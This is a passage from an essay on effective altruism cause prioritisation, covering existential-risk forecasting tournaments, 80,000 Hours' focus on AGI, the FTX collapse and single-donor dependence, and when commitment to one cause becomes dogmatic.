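The groups disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate. They think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs because they would not soon face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

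This counts against the hope that people with different frameworks will learn from each other just by talking. But the format made persuasion difficult. Participants who later discussed the tournament online recalled exchanging written comments with mostly anonymous teammates. One said they often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten their own reasoning by the time it came.

The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, so their median partly reflects the views of the community whose fears the tournament was testing. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The answer format may matter too. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1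 in …") instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, but nobody had measured it.

A participant in the same online discussion compared the superforecasters' medians with Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*. The figures are not quite comparable, because Ord counts every kind of existential catastrophe over a century and the superforecasters considered only extinction by 2100.

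| Risk | Superforecasters | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.01% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% |

AI comes first on both lists, so a donor who wanted to fund work on only the largest risk would choose AI either way. A donor who divided money among the three risks in proportion to their estimated size would give nuclear war 16 per cent and pandemics 2 per cent using the superforecasters' figures, but less than 1 per cent and 23 per cent using Ord's. A donor who diversifies by estimated risk therefore still has to decide whose estimates to trust.

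Some of the disagreement about AI concerns timing and the kind of harm. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI sceptics and people worried about AI. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. The median was 30 per cent among the sceptics and 40 per cent among the worried group. Two donors with those views might agree that AI is dangerous and still disagree about whether it deserves most of this decade's money.

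### What the first scores show

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts working within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and that both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend.

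The no-change rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. A forecaster using it would also predict every year that humanity will survive, and would be wrong only in the year humanity went extinct.

Experts were closer on AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
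| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results reflect the same rapid advance, so it is safer to count them as one piece of evidence. The experts gave that evidence about 2.5 times the probability the superforecasters did. Someone who had considered the two groups equally credible about the speed of AI progress should now be about 72 per cent confident in the experts' view.

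The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts may therefore have been more accurate about AI because they expected faster technological change in general, not because they had special insight into AI. The same expectation would have made them less accurate about hydrogen.

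These results don't show who is right about extinction, because the correlations between short-run accuracy and views about long-run risks were all close to zero. Someone can also predict AI's test scores perfectly and be wrong about whether people will keep control of it. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

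Accuracy depended much more on combining forecasts than on which group made them. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, while the best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. But both groups underestimated AI, and no method of averaging their forecasts could have corrected an error they shared.

### 80,000 Hours bets on AGI

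80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so its 2025 decision to focus on AGI changed how it used its staff more than what it believed. It argued in its original announcement (80,000 Hours, 2025) that AGI by 2030 was plausible, that few people were working on the risks, and that there was still time to influence AGI before laws and norms became fixed. It had too few researchers to cover AI well, and every article on another subject took time away from AI. It called the decision a bet that might fail.

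A commenter called Rocky thought 80,000 Hours should have launched a separate AI project and kept its old name for general career advice. Rocky argued that newer groups could not soon replace the reputation and trust it had built over thirteen years. Rocky also argued that if transformative AI was five years away, the world needed experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not they believed in short timelines. 80,000 Hours replied that it could not honestly convey how urgent it considered AI through a broad website, but that it would still cover pandemics and nuclear weapons where that would help AI go well.

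*80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, by a newcomer to effective altruism, accepts that the pivot might be justified but objects that 80,000 Hours did not consult the people who relied on it. *The soul of EA is in trouble* raises a deeper worry that a community might start to treat AI safety as the goal itself and forget the wider good it was meant to serve. 80,000 Hours says its values have not changed and that it would change its focus again if the evidence changed.

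80,000 Hours replaced "AGI by 2030" on its website with "AGI within the next decade" early in 2026. It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and gives neither period more than a 50% chance. People who retrain today may do more good if AGI arrives in 2033 than in 2028, so the later dates don't refute the strategy of focusing on AGI. But they do weaken the argument for dropping other subjects, since a nuclear or biosecurity specialist who starts training now would also have time to contribute.

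The critics' fears about the wider community are harder to check. 80,000 Hours accepted that other causes would become more neglected and invited people to start new career services for them. The field as a whole may lose little if people do so, but otherwise one organisation's reasonable specialisation will have narrowed it.

### FTX and dependence on one donor

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the longtermist in Chappell's example who would have bet the world's existence on a 51 per cent chance of doubling its value. By 2022 he had become one of the largest funders of work on existential risk. That November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay them. The staff of its charitable Future Fund resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and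 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024.

The Future Fund supported several causes, including AI and pandemics, but this variety didn't protect its grantees because all the money came from one source. If 100 projects each have a 10 per cent chance of losing their funding, ten will lose it on average, however many donors there are. With one donor, there is a 10 per cent chance that all 100 lose their funding at once, but with ten independent donors supporting ten projects each, the chance that at least half lose it is about 0.2 per cent.

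Bankman-Fried's taste for double-or-nothing bets was also a poor fit for a philanthropist. Karnofsky's point that philanthropists can afford long shots applies to grants but not to the fortune that pays for them, since a donor who loses the fortune can make no more grants. Diminishing returns make the bet worse, because on Karnofsky's guess doubling a fortune raises the good it can do by only 23 per cent. Even a risk-neutral donor should therefore refuse a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the fortune and a 49 per cent chance of losing it, since it cuts the expected good by 37 per cent (0.51 × 1.23 ≈ 0.63).

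FTX is much weaker evidence against committing to one cause. Its customers lost their money to fraud, which people with all sorts of values commit, and a donor can devote everything to AI safety without risking anyone's deposits. The collapse mainly shows that a field needs several sources of money as well as several ideas. Career advice still relies heavily on one funder. *80,000 Hours*, an entry on the reference site Longterm Wiki, puts Coefficient Giving's share of that organisation's funding at 80 per cent.

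### The plan in 2024

*Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay by a member of the AI safety community, describes the plan its author believed in two years earlier. The community would gain time, mainly through AI companies' voluntary promises to pause if their models became dangerous enough. It would use that time to get useful research from AI systems that were powerful but not too powerful, and turn the research into technical and political solutions. The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon and that people could not solve alignment without AI's help.

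| What people invested in | How it looked in early 2026, according to the essay |
|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments and other policies to buy time | Many of these plans had failed, while AI had advanced about as fast as the more aggressive forecasts |
| Anthropic, as a place for research and a source of influence | The community had gone largely "all-in" on the company and lost its independence, but Anthropic seemed likelier to take and keep the lead |
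| Practical alignment methods for current systems | These were going a fair bit better than expected |
| More ambitious technical research | Some of it had not paid off |

The plan included a range of activities, but they depended on one another. If promises did not gain enough time, less would remain for turning AI's research into solutions. That step had received the least thought, and many people had hoped to improvise it. The community had also come to depend on one company, much as the Future Fund's grantees had depended on one donor.

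The essay is one person's recollection, and the author says they wrote it very quickly. A commenter objected that this had been the plan of people around Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, not of the whole field, and that others had worked to keep different plans alive. If so, the field was more varied than the essay suggests. The author answers no to the question in the title, partly because practical alignment work had gone well and governments outside the United States seemed likelier to have some influence. A mixed record like this is a reason to revise a plan's weakest steps, but it doesn't show that a different plan would have done better.

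### People who committed early

The strongest evidence in favour of commitment is the study of AI risk itself. When Karnofsky first met its advocates in 2007, he found their ideas fascinating but saw no recognised experts who endorsed MIRI, the institute most associated with them. He writes in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), published by Open Philanthropy, that he assumed experts had good counterarguments but weren't bothering to make them. He thought he had found one himself, that future AI would probably work as a "tool" that answers questions rather than an "agent" that pursues goals. He published a long critique of MIRI in 2012.

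After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly had no concrete reason to dismiss the risk, but were uninterested or afraid of seeming unserious. Bostrom then made much the same case as MIRI in his book *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, the prominent researcher Stuart Russell agreed that the problem was real, and none of the critics Karnofsky read used his argument about tools. By early 2015 he had concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that hardly anyone had thought harder about the question than Bostrom and MIRI.

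The early advocates were right to take AI seriously, and their work gave later donors something to build on. If everyone had waited for recognised experts, as Karnofsky did, the field would have started years later. But the early advocates could still be wrong about what to do. MIRI's staff, for instance, seemed to think they might build AGI themselves, well ahead of everyone else.

People remember AI risk because it became important. Other determined groups committed themselves to ideas that came to nothing, and some did serious harm, like the campaigns that followed confident predictions of mass famine. The example of AI risk therefore doesn't show that funders should back whatever small, determined groups believe. FTX is just as unrepresentative, since people discuss it so much because it collapsed. This problem is hard to avoid, and Karnofsky's research has it too. He became more optimistic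 about speculative projects partly because of his team's review of 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, but a list of successes cannot show how many similar projects failed. He doubted that luck explained them all, since many came from a few very large foundations.

A fairer test would start with every unusual cause that people had taken up by, say, 2007, and follow them all. Nobody seems to have done this. Tetlock's study and the 2022 tournament are more reliable evidence than any of these cases because the researchers chose their questions before knowing the answers.

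The history of AI risk supports individuals concentrating on one cause more clearly than it supports the whole field doing so. MIRI could work on AI for years because it did not divide its staff among many causes. But in 2007 an outsider had no reliable way to tell that its idea would matter more than other strange ones. A funder facing many equally promising ideas gains by spreading its money only if a second group working on the same idea adds less than the first. That seems plausible for very neglected ideas, where the first few people often show that the problem exists.

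### When a commitment becomes dogmatic

How committed someone is to one cause or plan depends on how much effort they put into it. They are dogmatic about it if they can't name any evidence that would change their commitment, even if they spend only one afternoon a week on it. Someone who can name such evidence may spend ten years on AI safety without being dogmatic.

Karnofsky's earlier doubts passed this test, although he did not set it in advance. His view implied that AI researchers would reject *Superintelligence*, and when they didn't, he changed his mind. Many of Tetlock's hedgehogs failed the test, saying that their wrong forecasts had nearly come true or that it had been wiser to err on the side of caution. Almost none of them accepted that their correct forecasts might nearly have been wrong, which would have allowed their opponents the same excuse.

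80,000 Hours falls in between. It promised to look for signs that its strategy was going wrong, such as news about the path of AI or its own influence, but the announcement gave no figure or date. A commenter, untanglerfish, asked it to promise publicly to return to a broader focus if, for example, AI investment fell below a certain sum or models had not passed a named test by 2030. Gardner and Tetlock had proposed the same practice for public debate, in which advocates would say beforehand what results they expected and what would make them admit they were wrong.

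Such promises are hard to design. A threshold that everyone expects AI to meet would never trigger a review, while one that is too sensitive would make an organisation abandon a good strategy after a single slow year. No result available before a catastrophe could prove that the danger was never real. 80,000 Hours could also be right about AGI but wrong about its own usefulness, so it would need a separate test, such as how many of the people it advises take jobs they would not otherwise have found.

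People who diversify need such tests too. A funder who gives five worldviews the same shares every year, and cannot name any discovery that would change those shares, is as dogmatic as someone who gives everything to a single worldview.
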